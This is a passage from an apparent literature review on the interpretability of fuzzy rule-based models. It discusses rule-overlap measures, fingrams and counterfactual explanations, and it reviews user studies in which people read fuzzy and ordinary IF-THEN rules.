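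Another option is to make exceptions an explicit part of the model. *HFER* describes a classifier that starts with general rules based on a few broad labels and checks how reliable each one is. If a rule is not reliable enough, the method keeps it but adds narrower rules, with finer labels, for the cases that conflict with it. A printout could then present a narrower rule as "unless body mass index is very low and age is low". However, the exception would also have to override the general rule in the calculation for a reader to predict the output correctly.

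### Counting rules that fire together

The simplest measure of rule overlap is Average Fired Rules, the average number of rules that fire on an input. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011) uses it to estimate how easy a rule base is to understand. The study ran two searches for good classifiers. One minimised classification error and Average Fired Rules, and the other minimised error and an index of how well the rules satisfy logical properties. Lowering Average Fired Rules also lowered the logical index, but the reverse did not hold. A designer who can minimise only one of them would therefore do better to choose Average Fired Rules.

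The index is easy to compute but crude. In the bicycle model it is 4 on nearly every day between 20 and 30 °C. It would still be 4 on a day when one rule fired at 0.97 and the others at 0.03 or less, although such a day is easy to explain. With bell curves every rule always fires, so the index equals the number of rules unless the designer ignores rules that fire very weakly. The index also treats agreement and conflict between rules alike, so a woman for whom rules 2 and 3 fire adds as much to the average as one for whom rules 4 and 5 fire. A woman for whom no rule fires adds nothing, so gaps in the rule base improve the score.

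### Drawing the overlap

Fingrams are maps of rules that fire together, and they show more than an average can. *Fingrams* (2013) argues that researchers have usually neglected comprehensibility, which depends partly on the reasoning method, because it involves aspects of human thinking that are hard to formalise. The maps let researchers study the reasoning step without formalising how people think.

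To draw one, a program runs a dataset through the rule base and records how strongly each pair of rules fires on the same cases. It then removes the less important links, because the full network is usually too dense to read, and arranges the rest as a graph. Each rule is a node, and a thicker line means a stronger connection. In the original version, larger nodes stand for rules that cover more cases, and colours show each rule's conclusion, so a link between nodes of different colours may indicate a conflict.

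Pancho, Alonso and colleagues, in *Interpretability analysis of fuzzy association rules supported by fingrams*, adapted the method to rules that describe which properties tend to occur together. Their measure of the link from rule i to rule j is

mᵢⱼ = 1 − Σ |Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)| / Σ Fᵢ(x)

where Fᵢ(x) is the firing strength of rule i on case x, and the sums run over the cases on which rule i fires. Suppose the preeclampsia data contained three women with high blood pressure. Rule 4 fires on them at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and rule 5 fires only on the first, at 0.6. The link from rule 5 to rule 4 is 1 − 0/0.6 = 1, because rule 4 fires just as strongly wherever rule 5 does. The link in the other direction is 1 − (0 + 0.8 + 0.4)/1.8 = 0.33. The two arrows show at a glance that rule 5 covers a special case of rule 4, which a reader of a long list could miss.

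Pancho and colleagues tried the method on a poll in which people rated how feminine 23 chairs looked. A program used the women's answers to learn 31 rules about the ratings and the chairs' shapes. The graph separated into one group of rules about very feminine chairs and another about less feminine ones. It also showed that two rules fired on the same chairs to the same degree. These rules differed only in whether the distance between a chair's legs was "low" or "very low", and someone reading them would reasonably assume that they described different chairs.

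This helps a designer find redundant or contradictory rules, but it is less clear that it helps a user. Pancho and colleagues describe the graph as a tool for expert analysis and did not test it with readers. A graph of the whole dataset also does not explain why one woman received a score of 0.41. *Enhancing Fingrams to deal with precise fuzzy systems* adds one view of everything involved in the inference for a single case and another of the cases no rule covers. The first is closer to what a doctor would need, though the doctor would still have to know how the rules it shows combine.

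### Naming only the strongest rule

Many explanations avoid the problem by mentioning only one rule. Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi do this for Mamdani classifiers in *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems*. They acknowledge that an input usually fires more than one rule, but keep only the strongest so the explanation stays concise.

Such an explanation is accurate for a classifier in which the strongest rule decides, but it would be misleading for the bicycle model that predicts numbers. It could explain a prediction of 56.8 hires as "Demand is high because it is warm and calm", although 56.8 is mostly medium on the model's own curves.

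Zhang and colleagues also want to tell users what would have changed the result. Their method selects the rule with the desired conclusion whose condition is most similar to the strongest rule's. It measures similarity by adding up the Jaccard indices of the conditions' fuzzy sets. Suppose the owner of the bicycle stand asks what would have made the day ordinary instead of busy. The hot-and-calm rule scores 0.14 + 1 = 1.14 and the warm-and-windy rule scores 1 + 0.33 = 1.33, so the method selects the second. It then calculates how far the inputs are from the values that fit this rule best, which are 20 °C and a wind of 20 km/h. The owner would learn that the day would have been ordinary if it had been 4 °C cooler and the wind 15 km/h stronger.

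That is true, but a much smaller change would have been enough. The classifier switches to "ordinary" as soon as the temperature passes 25 °C, just over one degree above the actual 24 °C. Zhang and colleagues aim for the smallest change that gives the desired output, but moving every input to the peak of its set can change the inputs far more than necessary. The explanation also leaves out the hot-and-calm rule, which was already firing at 0.4 and would have taken over first. Listing the runner-up rule and its firing strength would add one line and show the owner how close the decision was.

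### Overlap in rule models that are not fuzzy

Overlapping rules also reduce clarity in models with sharp thresholds. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) examined the methods RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS on five datasets. In RuleFit, for example, each rule has a positive or negative coefficient, and the model sums the coefficients of all the rules that apply to a case.

In a RuleFit model of crab measurements, two rules used the same three variables with slightly different thresholds. Each covered 38 crabs in the training data, 36 of them the same. One rule had a coefficient of −1.23 and the other +0.17, so for nearly the same crabs, one lowered the prediction and the other raised it slightly. Among seven other rules about two of the variables, there were ten pairs in which one rule covered every case the other did. Across the five datasets, the average number of RuleFit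 rules that applied to a case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2, and one crab matched 35. The concern is how much mental work it takes to trace a prediction, though Krishnamoorthy stresses that none of this is a mathematical error.

A Mamdani model with the same amount of overlap would arguably be harder to trace. A reader can add the effects of the two crab rules, −1.23 and 0.17, to get their joint effect of −1.06. Adding the effects of the bicycle rules does not give their joint effect, as the gap between 5.3 and 24.6 hires showed.

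Krishnamoorthy proposes a model that limits the problem by allowing each measured variable to appear in only one of several small decision trees. Exactly one branch of each tree then applies to a case. A strict version, which also kept those variables out of the model's remaining terms, lowered the average AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 1.8 percentage points. That is a small loss if it makes predictions much easier to check. Krishnamoorthy has an interest in showing the weaknesses of the older methods, but anyone can inspect the conflicting rules. Krishnamoorthy counts conditions, conflicts and active rules but does not measure their effect on people, and acknowledges that these counts are not the same as human effort. Only studies with domain experts, Krishnamoorthy adds, could establish whether reducing them improves review times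 and decisions.

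## What studies of people reading fuzzy rules have found

Only a few researchers have studied how people read fuzzy rules, and most of them collected opinions instead of testing what people could work out from the rules. The opinions still show whether people agree on what makes a model clear and whether they prefer words to numbers. One study set a task with right and wrong answers, and its participants missed most of the classifier's mistakes.

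### Whether people agree on which model is clear

Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez ran a web poll for *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* to evaluate the most widely used interpretability indices. The answers varied widely, but the researchers identified some user profiles, so the disagreement was probably not just noise. Razak and colleagues conclude from the poll that people feel much more confident ranking models by interpretability than giving each one a number.

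A follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, used the poll to build the kind of adaptable index the earlier study had recommended. The index arranges the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy.

Razak and colleagues asked 25 people at a fuzzy-systems conference in Naples in 2017 to rank classifiers that sort irises into three species by the length and width of their sepals and petals. An A4 card showed each classifier's structure, membership functions and complete rule set. A flat version had one large rule base. A parallel version had one small rule base for the sepals, one for the petals and a third that combined their outputs. A serial version had three small rule bases in a chain, each passing its output to the next. The researchers had designed these classifiers, so the rules did not come from a neuro-fuzzy network.

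The participants ranked the three versions from most to least interpretable, first with two labels per measurement and then with three. Some ranked versions equally, so the first-place rankings total slightly more than 25.

| Version | Labels per measurement | Rules | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 16 | 5 | 12 | 2.28 |
| Parallel | 2 | 12 | 19 | 2 | 1.32 |
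| Serial | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 2.48 |
| Flat | 3 | 81 | 5 | 15 | 2.40 |
| Parallel | 3 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 1.40 |
| Serial | 3 | 27 | 4 | 10 | 2.24 |

The parallel version was ranked first by 76% of participants in one round and 72% in the other, compared with 8% and 16% for the serial version. Both versions have the same number of rules, with two conditions in each, so the usual counts of rules and conditions can't explain the preference. A likely reason is that the parallel version follows the structure of the flower, so a reader can think about the sepals and the petals separately.

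With three labels per measurement, the serial version had a third as many rules as the flat version, but its average rank was only slightly better. With two labels, it had four fewer rules and ranked slightly worse. Ishibuchi and colleagues had already shown with artificial problems that the simplest classifier is not always the clearest, and these rankings suggest that people who know fuzzy systems often agree.

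The participants also ranked the versions by how complex they would be to design. They split evenly over the flat version with 16 rules, which 12 ranked as the least complex and 12 as the most complex. Razak and colleagues then checked whether people who found a version interpretable also found it simple to design. The correlation was statistically significant only for the flat version, at 0.42 with two labels and 0.41 with three. For the parallel version it was 0.05 and 0.23, and for the serial version 0.32 and 0.28. They conclude that a less complex design is not always more interpretable, especially in a hierarchy.

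That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations support it only weakly. A sample of 25 people is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.32 from one of 0.42, even if only the second is statistically significant. Razak and colleagues warn that their sample gave them little statistical power. The rankings are better evidence because the gap between the parallel and serial versions is so large.

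However, the rankings measure experts' preferences, and nobody had to classify a flower using the rules. The parallel version might well have made that easier, because at most four rules in each small rule base fire at once, compared with up to 16 in the flat version. But a reader would also have to carry two intermediate results into the third rule base, and people who only look at a card may not notice how much work that takes.

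*Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, by Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, presents FuzzIC, a tool that computes various interpretability criteria from the literature for a given rule base, and reports a user study of those criteria. Some criteria mattered less than expected, but others captured characteristics that significantly improved interpretability in practical applications. These findings are more useful to designers than another combined index would be, because a designer who gives up accuracy to satisfy a criterion would want to know if users hardly notice it. The study concerned interpretability, though, and people may still be unable to predict the output of a rule base that scores well on it.

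### Whether people prefer words to numbers

Hagras argues for fuzzy rules on the grounds that people are more comfortable with words like "close" and "slippery" than with numbers like "2.5 m" and "10%". In *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) compared verbal and numerical explanations of the same fuzzy classifier. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

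The classifier sorted beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. Its rules came from FURIA, the accuracy-oriented rule learner that Mencar and Castiello also tested, not from a neuro-fuzzy network. FURIA's curves have no names, so a program translated them into words that expert brewers had defined, such as "straw" and "amber". It cut each curve at 101 heights, found the brewers' word with the most similar range at each height, and chose the word that was the closest match at the most heights. The participants saw a beer's measurements, the reason for its classification and three counterfactual explanations, two verbal and one numerical, but not the rule base.

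One of the beers was a Belgian strong ale with a colour value of 28, a bitterness of 38 and 9.1% alcohol. These were the explanations of what would have made it a stout, with the average ratings that 18 people gave them on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | What would have to be true | Trustworthiness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short verbal | The colour is black | 4.39 | 3.89 |
| Long verbal | Bitterness is low or low-medium, colour is black, and strength is standard, high or very high | 4.94 | 4.78 |
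| Numerical | The colour is darker (30.501) and the strength is lower (0.078) | 5.83 | 5.83 |

The numerical version also includes the word "darker" before the figure, so the study compared labels to a mixture of words and numbers.

The three explanations conflict. According to the short one, a change of colour is enough. The long one also requires less bitterness, because 38 counts as medium-high. The numerical one lowers the strength instead of the bitterness. Only the numerical one is guaranteed to be right about the model, because the program that produced it accepts a set of values only if the classifier then labels the beer "stout". But it may change more than necessary, since the program's search does not always find the smallest change. The participants rated how accurate each explanation seemed, but nobody asked them how the classifier would label a black beer with 9.1% alcohol.

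In this first survey, each of the 18 participants rated all three versions for five beers. Seventeen of them had a master's degree or doctorate, 12 worked on explainable AI and nine on fuzzy logic, so they were not lay users. The averages over the five beers were:

| | Short verbal | Long verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.64 | 5.09 | 4.94 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
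| Accuracy | 4.56 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| Relevance | 4.76 | 4.21 | 5.10 |
| Readability | 5.70 | 4.21 | 5.67 |

The numerical version was rated highest for trustworthiness and accuracy, which doesn't fit the idea that people find words more convincing. Its lead in trustworthiness depends entirely on the strong ale. Over the other four beers, the short verbal version averages 4.69 for trustworthiness and the numerical one 4.63, while the numerical version keeps a small lead in accuracy, 4.82 against 4.72. Perhaps the participants judged the short explanation by what they knew about beer and marked it down for ignoring that stouts are usually weaker than 9.1%.

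Stepin and colleagues also wanted to predict such ratings without asking people, so they devised a complexity score. Half of it depends on the length of the explanation in characters, with 150 or more counting as the maximum. The other half depends on how much of the vocabulary the explanation uses:

complexity = 0.5 × length / 150 + 0.5 × (1/3) × Σ (terms used / terms available)

The sum covers the features that the explanation mentions, and 3 is the number of features in the data. The short explanation for the strong ale has 46 characters and uses one of the five colour terms, so its score is 0.153 + 0.033 = 0.186. The long one has 130 characters and uses two of the four terms for bitterness, one of the five for colour and three of the four for strength, so its score is 0.433 + 0.242 = 0.675.

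Across the 15 explanations, those that were more complex by this score seemed less readable (a correlation of −0.871) and less relevant (−0.688), but more informative (0.545). The long verbal version often lists conditions that the beer already meets, which may be why it seemed less relevant. For a barleywine that might have been an IPA, for example, it required the colour to be pale, straw or amber, although the beer was already amber.

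The score's strong correlation with readability isn't surprising, because Stepin and colleagues defined readability as how grammatical an explanation seemed, and a long list of alternatives joined by "or" reads awkwardly. The score had no significant correlation with trustworthiness or accuracy.

Participants complained that the first survey, which asked for 75 ratings, was too long. The second survey used the same five beers, but each of its 60 participants saw only one version of the explanations and rated only trustworthiness and satisfaction, from 1 to 5. Most were again highly educated, and about a quarter of those who gave their field named fuzzy logic.

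| | Short verbal | Long verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.38 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| Satisfaction | 3.10 | 2.86 | 3.22 |

The short verbal and numerical versions were now rated almost equally trustworthy. The numerical version again did best on the strong ale, scoring 3.80 against 3.30 for both verbal versions. The complexity score was not significantly correlated with either rating. Together, the two surveys give little reason to think that experts trust either numbers or words more. They do suggest that a long verbal explanation is a poor choice, since it was rated least trustworthy in both.

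Both surveys measured how people reacted to explanations, which is closest to measuring reported understanding. Stepin and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to the kind of people they asked, and they plan to include lay users in later work. They also left out every beer that the classifier got wrong, to avoid misleading explanations. That makes sense for comparing wordings, but it means the ratings cover only cases in which people could safely trust the classifier.

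Other researchers have also found that people generally like verbal explanations but criticise the text. According to Stepin and colleagues, Baaj and Poli reported in 2019 that explanations in linguistic terms seemed rather satisfactory and convincing, though too repetitive for a general audience. A pilot study in psychiatry, described in *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. The researchers related features of patients' voices to their mental states in bipolar disorder and depression, and expressed the results as fuzzy association rules and linguistic summaries. For the bicycle stand, a linguistic summary might be "on most warm days, demand is high".

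Seventy-five percent of respondents agreed that these interpretations addressed important aspects of the clinical problem, and 91.7% agreed that additional interpretations would help psychiatrists in daily care. They were more critical of the interpretations' clarity and the evidence behind them. Both percentages are consistent with a group as small as 12.

The high figures are for usefulness, and people can find something useful without finding it clear. A psychiatrist, for example, may want a summary of a patient's voice recordings because no other information is available. The lower ratings for clarity are more direct evidence of whether the rules are understandable, and Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues accept that the text needs to be shorter and clearer. This study, too, recorded what people said they understood, and its material did not come from a neuro-fuzzy network.

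### Whether people can catch a classifier's mistakes

In *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (2024), Fernández, Gámez and colleagues went beyond ratings and gave people a task that could be scored. They recruited 26 researchers, 20 with doctorates and six with master's degrees, through the mailing lists of fuzzy-systems societies. Each participant judged whether a fuzzy decision tree's classifications of four beers were correct, doubtful or incorrect. The tree had misclassified two of the four.

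The participants had far more information than most users would get. The screen showed a picture of the whole tree, with the parts that applied to the beer shown in green and their membership degrees underneath. It also listed the usual properties of each style, such as brown or black color and standard strength for stouts. A sentence below the picture explained the classification. Experts had defined the fuzzy sets in advance, so the labels had not drifted as they can in a neuro-fuzzy network.

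Half the participants got only a plain explanation, for example that a beer was a stout because of its colour and strength. For the other half, the program added whether each of these properties was usual for the style. The table shows how many of the 13 people in each group gave each answer. The tree was confident when the winning style was well ahead of the runner-up.

| The tree's answer | Explanation | "Correct" | "Doubtful" | "Incorrect" |
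|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | plain | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, confident | with context | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, not confident | plain | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Right, not confident | with context | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong, confident | plain | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong, confident | with context | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong, not confident | plain | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong, not confident | with context | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the added context helps people detect errors. People who had it recognised five of 26 wrong classifications, while the others recognised two of 26. But they report no significance test. If the two kinds of explanation worked equally well and the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The context also made people slower on all four beers. For the last beer in the table, they took 82 seconds on average instead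 of 29.

Together, the two groups accepted 32 of the 52 wrong classifications as correct (62%), doubted 13 and rejected only seven. Across all four beers, the group with context gave the right answer 48% of the time and the other group 42%. Someone who said "correct" every time would have scored 50%. This comparison is a little harsh, because it gives no credit for answering "doubtful" when a classification was wrong. Still, the participants were specialists in fuzzy systems and could see the full tree.

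Even so, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task, six were neutral and three disagreed. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to what they can do with it.

The participants had to judge whether the tree had identified the beer correctly, so the results don't show that they failed to understand how it reached its answer. By the list of usual properties, a straw-coloured beer of medium-high bitterness is typical of both Pilsner and IPA. A person could therefore follow every step the tree took to reach "Pilsner" and still be unable to tell that the beer was really an IPA. Someone who knew about beer could also spot a mistake without understanding the tree at all.

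The survey included what Fernández and colleagues call a comprehension check, but it was meant to test whether people had understood the instructions. The check used a practice beer. Of the 26 people, 21 called its classification correct and five had doubts, and the researchers accepted both answers as valid.

The explanations also had a flaw that might have made the tree harder to follow. The tree adds up the support from all the rules that fire, so one prediction can depend on several rules, which the program merges into a single sentence. In an example from Fernández and colleagues, one rule concludes "stout" for a brown beer of standard strength and another for a black beer of session strength, the weakest of the four levels. The merged sentence attributes the result to a "Brown/Black color and a Session/Standard Strength". This is easier to read than the two rules because it leaves out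 which colour goes with which strength, but a reader could easily think that a rule covers brown beers of session strength, although neither rule does.

### What researchers have not tested

A limited search found no study of whether people understand Mamdani rules from a neuro-fuzzy network, although one may exist. The studies of irises, beers and psychiatric patients come closest, but they avoid several difficulties such a network presents.

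The iris and beer models are classifiers, so no participant had to defuzzify an output. These studies therefore don't show how often people can work out a numeric prediction from a set of rules, even roughly.

The labels in the beer studies came from experts, and nobody measured how inaccurate readers' predictions become when training moves the curves that define the words. According to Razak and colleagues, Balázs and Kóczy interviewed users about what "hot" means to them for a separate 2012 paper. The next step would be to compare such answers with the curves of a trained network.

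The iris and beer studies also did not include a non-fuzzy model. Stepin and colleagues compared verbal and numerical descriptions of the same fuzzy classifier, so the dispute between Hagras and Hüllermeier remains open.

Most of the known participants were researchers, and many worked on fuzzy systems or explainable AI. They can read a membership function, which a nurse or the owner of a bicycle stand probably can't. They may also be more inclined than others to favor fuzzy rules. Alonso, whose work supports the conditional view, co-authored the web poll, both beer studies and the psychiatric pilot. Not all the results favor fuzzy explanations, so there is no particular reason to suspect bias, but it would be better if more of the evidence came from people with no stake in the field.

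The groups were also small. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly after reading a decision tree and 75% after reading fuzzy rules. That difference would be important, but a researcher who asked each person one question would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but probably not to the 13 per group in the error-detection study.

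Such a test would need little new material, because the iris cards already showed the structure, the curves and all the rules. A researcher could give people a flower's measurements and ask which species the classifier will choose, and which measurement they would change to get a different species. The researcher could then check their answers by running the classifier.

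## What comprehension tests with ordinary IF-THEN rules add

Researchers have run tests like this with ordinary IF-THEN rules, whose conditions are either true or false. They give people a model and a case, ask what the model will conclude, and record how accurately and quickly people answer. The results are relevant to fuzzy rules because a reader of a Mamdani rule base also has to find the rules that apply, check their conditions and keep track of their conclusions. If people struggle with these steps in ordinary rules, they will probably not find them easier when conditions can be partly true.

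### Tables, trees and sentences

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared several formats, including decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome for each. According to Lage, Chen and colleagues in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people who worked with credit-scoring models preferred the tables to the other formats and used them more accurately.

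Model size also affected comprehension. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim report in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that people in a study by Huysmans and colleagues answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were more complex. The relationship was weaker in parts of the study, and it is unclear whether the participants knew anything about the subject matter. A 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues, which timed people as they used decision trees, also found that more complex trees were harder to understand.

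Presumably, the owner of the bicycle stand would find the right rule faster in a table than in a list, but a table would not help the owner combine four rules that fire at once.

Trees also did better than text in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), where people had to predict the decisions of an agent, a program that had learned by trial and error. Those who saw its policy as a tree got about 1.3 more predictions right, on average, than those who read a modified text version. Yet participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree, so how much people like reading fuzzy rules may not show how well they understand them. The more experience participants had in computer science, the more the results favoured trees and programs over text, so a format that suits engineers may not suit their customers.

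*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports a test in which graduate students in machine learning worked out what would change a prediction and identified high-risk groups. They did at least as well with decision trees as with the other models tested. However, they had more relevant training than most users.

### Independent rules and ordered lists

How rules are connected can matter more than how many there are. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) compared two kinds of rule model. In a decision set, each rule applies independently, so the order doesn't matter. In a decision list, "else" joins the rules, so a rule applies only if none of the rules above it did.

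When several rules match a case, a decision list uses the first one. The decision sets that Lakkaraju and colleagues tested used the matching rule that had performed best on the training data, and assigned the most common class to cases that matched no rule. Their learning method penalised overlap, but the program still had to break a tie or fall back on the most common class in 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset.

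The participants were 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each saw either a set or a list that a program had learned from medical records, answered ten true-or-false questions, and wrote two descriptions of the patients the model would diagnose with a given disease.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
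| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

The last two figures for the list are imprecise because so few of its descriptions were correct. The gap in accuracy is much more reliable, and the students' mistakes help explain it. Most students described a disease as a collection of separate conditions, whether they had the set or the list. That is correct for a set, but it leaves out that a rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule did.

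The usual counts of rules and conditions would probably have favoured the list. On the medical records, the set had 12 rules with 38 conditions in total. The list had 11 rules averaging 8.46 conditions, but Lakkaraju and colleagues counted the conditions of all earlier rules as part of each rule. If the printed rules were about equally long, the whole list contained only about 15 conditions. The students therefore apparently did worse with the model that had less text.

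The test provides little evidence about how people cope with overlapping rules, though. One sample question asks whether one can be certain that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. Under the example rules, the answer is no, because the lung cancer rule also requires an age of at least 50. But a 60-year-old who met the whole rule might also meet a rule for depression, and the model could break the tie in favor of depression. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that every true-or-false question had an unambiguous answer, so the students probably never had to resolve such a conflict.

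### Length, repetition and new concepts

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow people down most. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. The participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

The three tasks were to choose a suitable food or medicine, check whether a suggested one was suitable, and say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. These are close to the questions this report uses to define comprehension. Lage and colleagues asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

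They varied one or two features of the rules at a time and estimated how much longer people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more appearance of each relevant condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

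By these estimates, going from two rules to ten adds eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine, and repetition had none for either. Length had a significant effect for only one of the two, which is food according to the text of both papers but medicine according to the p-values in their tables.

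A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. Some rule sets named it and defined it on a separate line, while others spelled it out each time. Every participant in this experiment worked with both kinds. People took eight seconds longer with named concepts for food and 13 seconds longer for medicine, although Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help by making the rules shorter. The extra lines may have slowed people down by making the rules harder to scan.

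None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because people took the time they needed. The type of question did affect it. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were less than a quarter as high for questions about a changed fact as for plain predictions. Someone who can work out what a model predicts may therefore be unable to say what would change the prediction, so a comprehension test should ask about both.

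People's ratings of difficulty largely followed their response times, so opinions can sometimes be a fair guide to performance. But Lage and colleagues point out that participants received a fixed fee, so those who finished faster earned more per hour. Participants may have disliked the slow questions for that reason.

The results also cover only people who solved a set of three practice questions within two attempts. After a few other exclusions, 367 of the 900 participants remained. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but Lage and colleagues also think the tasks were hard for lay people. The alien rules were short and had no membership functions, so this difficulty casts doubt on CiTIUS's claim that readers can easily understand fuzzy rules "no matter their background".

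A good display may make longer rule bases manageable. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents an interactive chart of rules. Nine people aged 22 to 30 used it to examine a list of 20 rules with one to three conditions each, and they answered most questions correctly. They took longer on a task that required comparing several rules and features, which readers of a fuzzy rule base have to do for most inputs.

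### Longer rules can seem more plausible

People do not necessarily find short rules more convincing, even if they can apply them faster. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim call one model more plausible than another if users are more likely to accept it. To study plausibility, they showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases, and asked which was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Across this and related experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements.

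Participants showed no preference for shorter rules in any of the four domains, and in two they preferred longer ones. Two rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms illustrate why. One requires only a foul smell. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk. The first covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the second 2,192, and neither covers any edible ones. A mushroom picker can check the first by smell alone, but Fürnkranz and colleagues find rules like the second more convincing because they use several criteria.

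They relate the preference to known biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Their participants were not experts in these subjects and were told to judge how plausible the rules seemed, not to check them. The result does not contradict the evidence that length slows people down, because nobody had to apply a rule.

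Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. In that study, 100 students compared pairs of models and stated their preferences, so it too measured opinions.

A long fuzzy rule might impress readers for the same reason. The two autism rules with 19 conditions each may look thorough to a clinician, even though nobody could easily tell which condition reverses the conclusion.

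### Measuring performance, comprehension and satisfaction together

More recently, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, measured both what people could do and what they thought. They compared two programs, UFCE and DiCE, that suggest how to change an input to get a different prediction and let users limit the changes suggested. The underlying model was a logistic regression, not a fuzzy rule base, but the experiment's design would suit fuzzy rules too.

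Participants played a game in which they had to keep an alien healthy by choosing how many leaves from each of five plants to feed it. Only three of the plants mattered, and leaves used up a limited budget. After an unsuccessful attempt, a help button appeared that gave one group suggestions from UFCE and another group suggestions from DiCE. A control group received no suggestions. Of the 101 people who took part, 86 finished the game and the questionnaire. Suffian and colleagues removed 13 who failed an attention check and three whose data the system had stored incorrectly, which left 70 (24 in the control group, 20 with UFCE and 26 with DiCE).

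They measured three things:

- Task performance was the score for keeping the alien healthy on three planets. People with UFCE scored highest, followed by those with DiCE and then the control group, and all the differences were statistically significant.
- Comprehension was the ability to say afterwards which plants had mattered. Both groups with suggestions did better than the control group, with no significant difference between them.
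- Satisfaction and trust came from a questionnaire. Only one of eight satisfaction questions showed a significant difference between UFCE and DiCE, and the three groups trusted the system's predictions about equally.

Suffian and colleagues would have concluded that the suggestions made no difference if they had measured only trust in the predictions. From the scores alone, they might have concluded that people with UFCE understood the model better than people with DiCE, but the question about plants did not confirm this. A player can also raise the score by following a suggestion without understanding it. Suffian and colleagues warn against taking their participants' success as proof that they fully understood how the system worked.

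The abstract is more positive about satisfaction and trust than the results for most individual questions justify. Suffian helped develop UFCE. The groups were also too small to detect medium-sized differences reliably. The results are consistent with the 2021 study of trees and text, which found that performance and opinions can differ, but the experiment does not test the earlier findings about the length or structure of rules.

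To adapt the design, a researcher could give one group the bicycle rules, another an equally accurate decision tree, and a third no explanation. Participants would try to find weather for which the model predicts a given number of hires. They would then say which inputs mattered and what the model would predict for new days, to test whether they could use what they had learned without help.

### What carries over to fuzzy rules

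Longer sets of fuzzy rules probably also take more time to understand, since people have to read these rules one by one too. The estimates of about one second per rule are probably too low for fuzzy rules, because a reader of ordinary rules can skip a rule as soon as one condition is false. At 24 °C and 5 km/h, a reader of the bicycle rules cannot skip any, because all four conditions hold to some degree.

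Rule overlap may make a fuzzy model harder to understand, even though repeated conditions had only a small effect with the alien rules. In those rules, repetition mainly gave people more places to look. In the bicycle model, "warm" appears in two rules, and both can change the prediction for the same day.

None of these tests asked people to work with partial membership or blended conclusions. A reader of the bicycle rules has to do both to work out the number of hires. People would probably make more mistakes with these steps than without them, but the tests don't show how many more.

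The students read each rule in a decision list as if it stood alone, although the word "else" showed that it did not. Fuzzy rules look just as independent and lack even that cue, so readers of the bicycle rules would probably say that warm, calm days bring high demand, and overlook that the other three rules pull the prediction down to 56.8 hires. This is an inference from one study of 47 students, but it fits how the model works. The favourable results for decision sets should apply best to fuzzy classifiers in which the strongest rule alone determines the class and few rules overlap.

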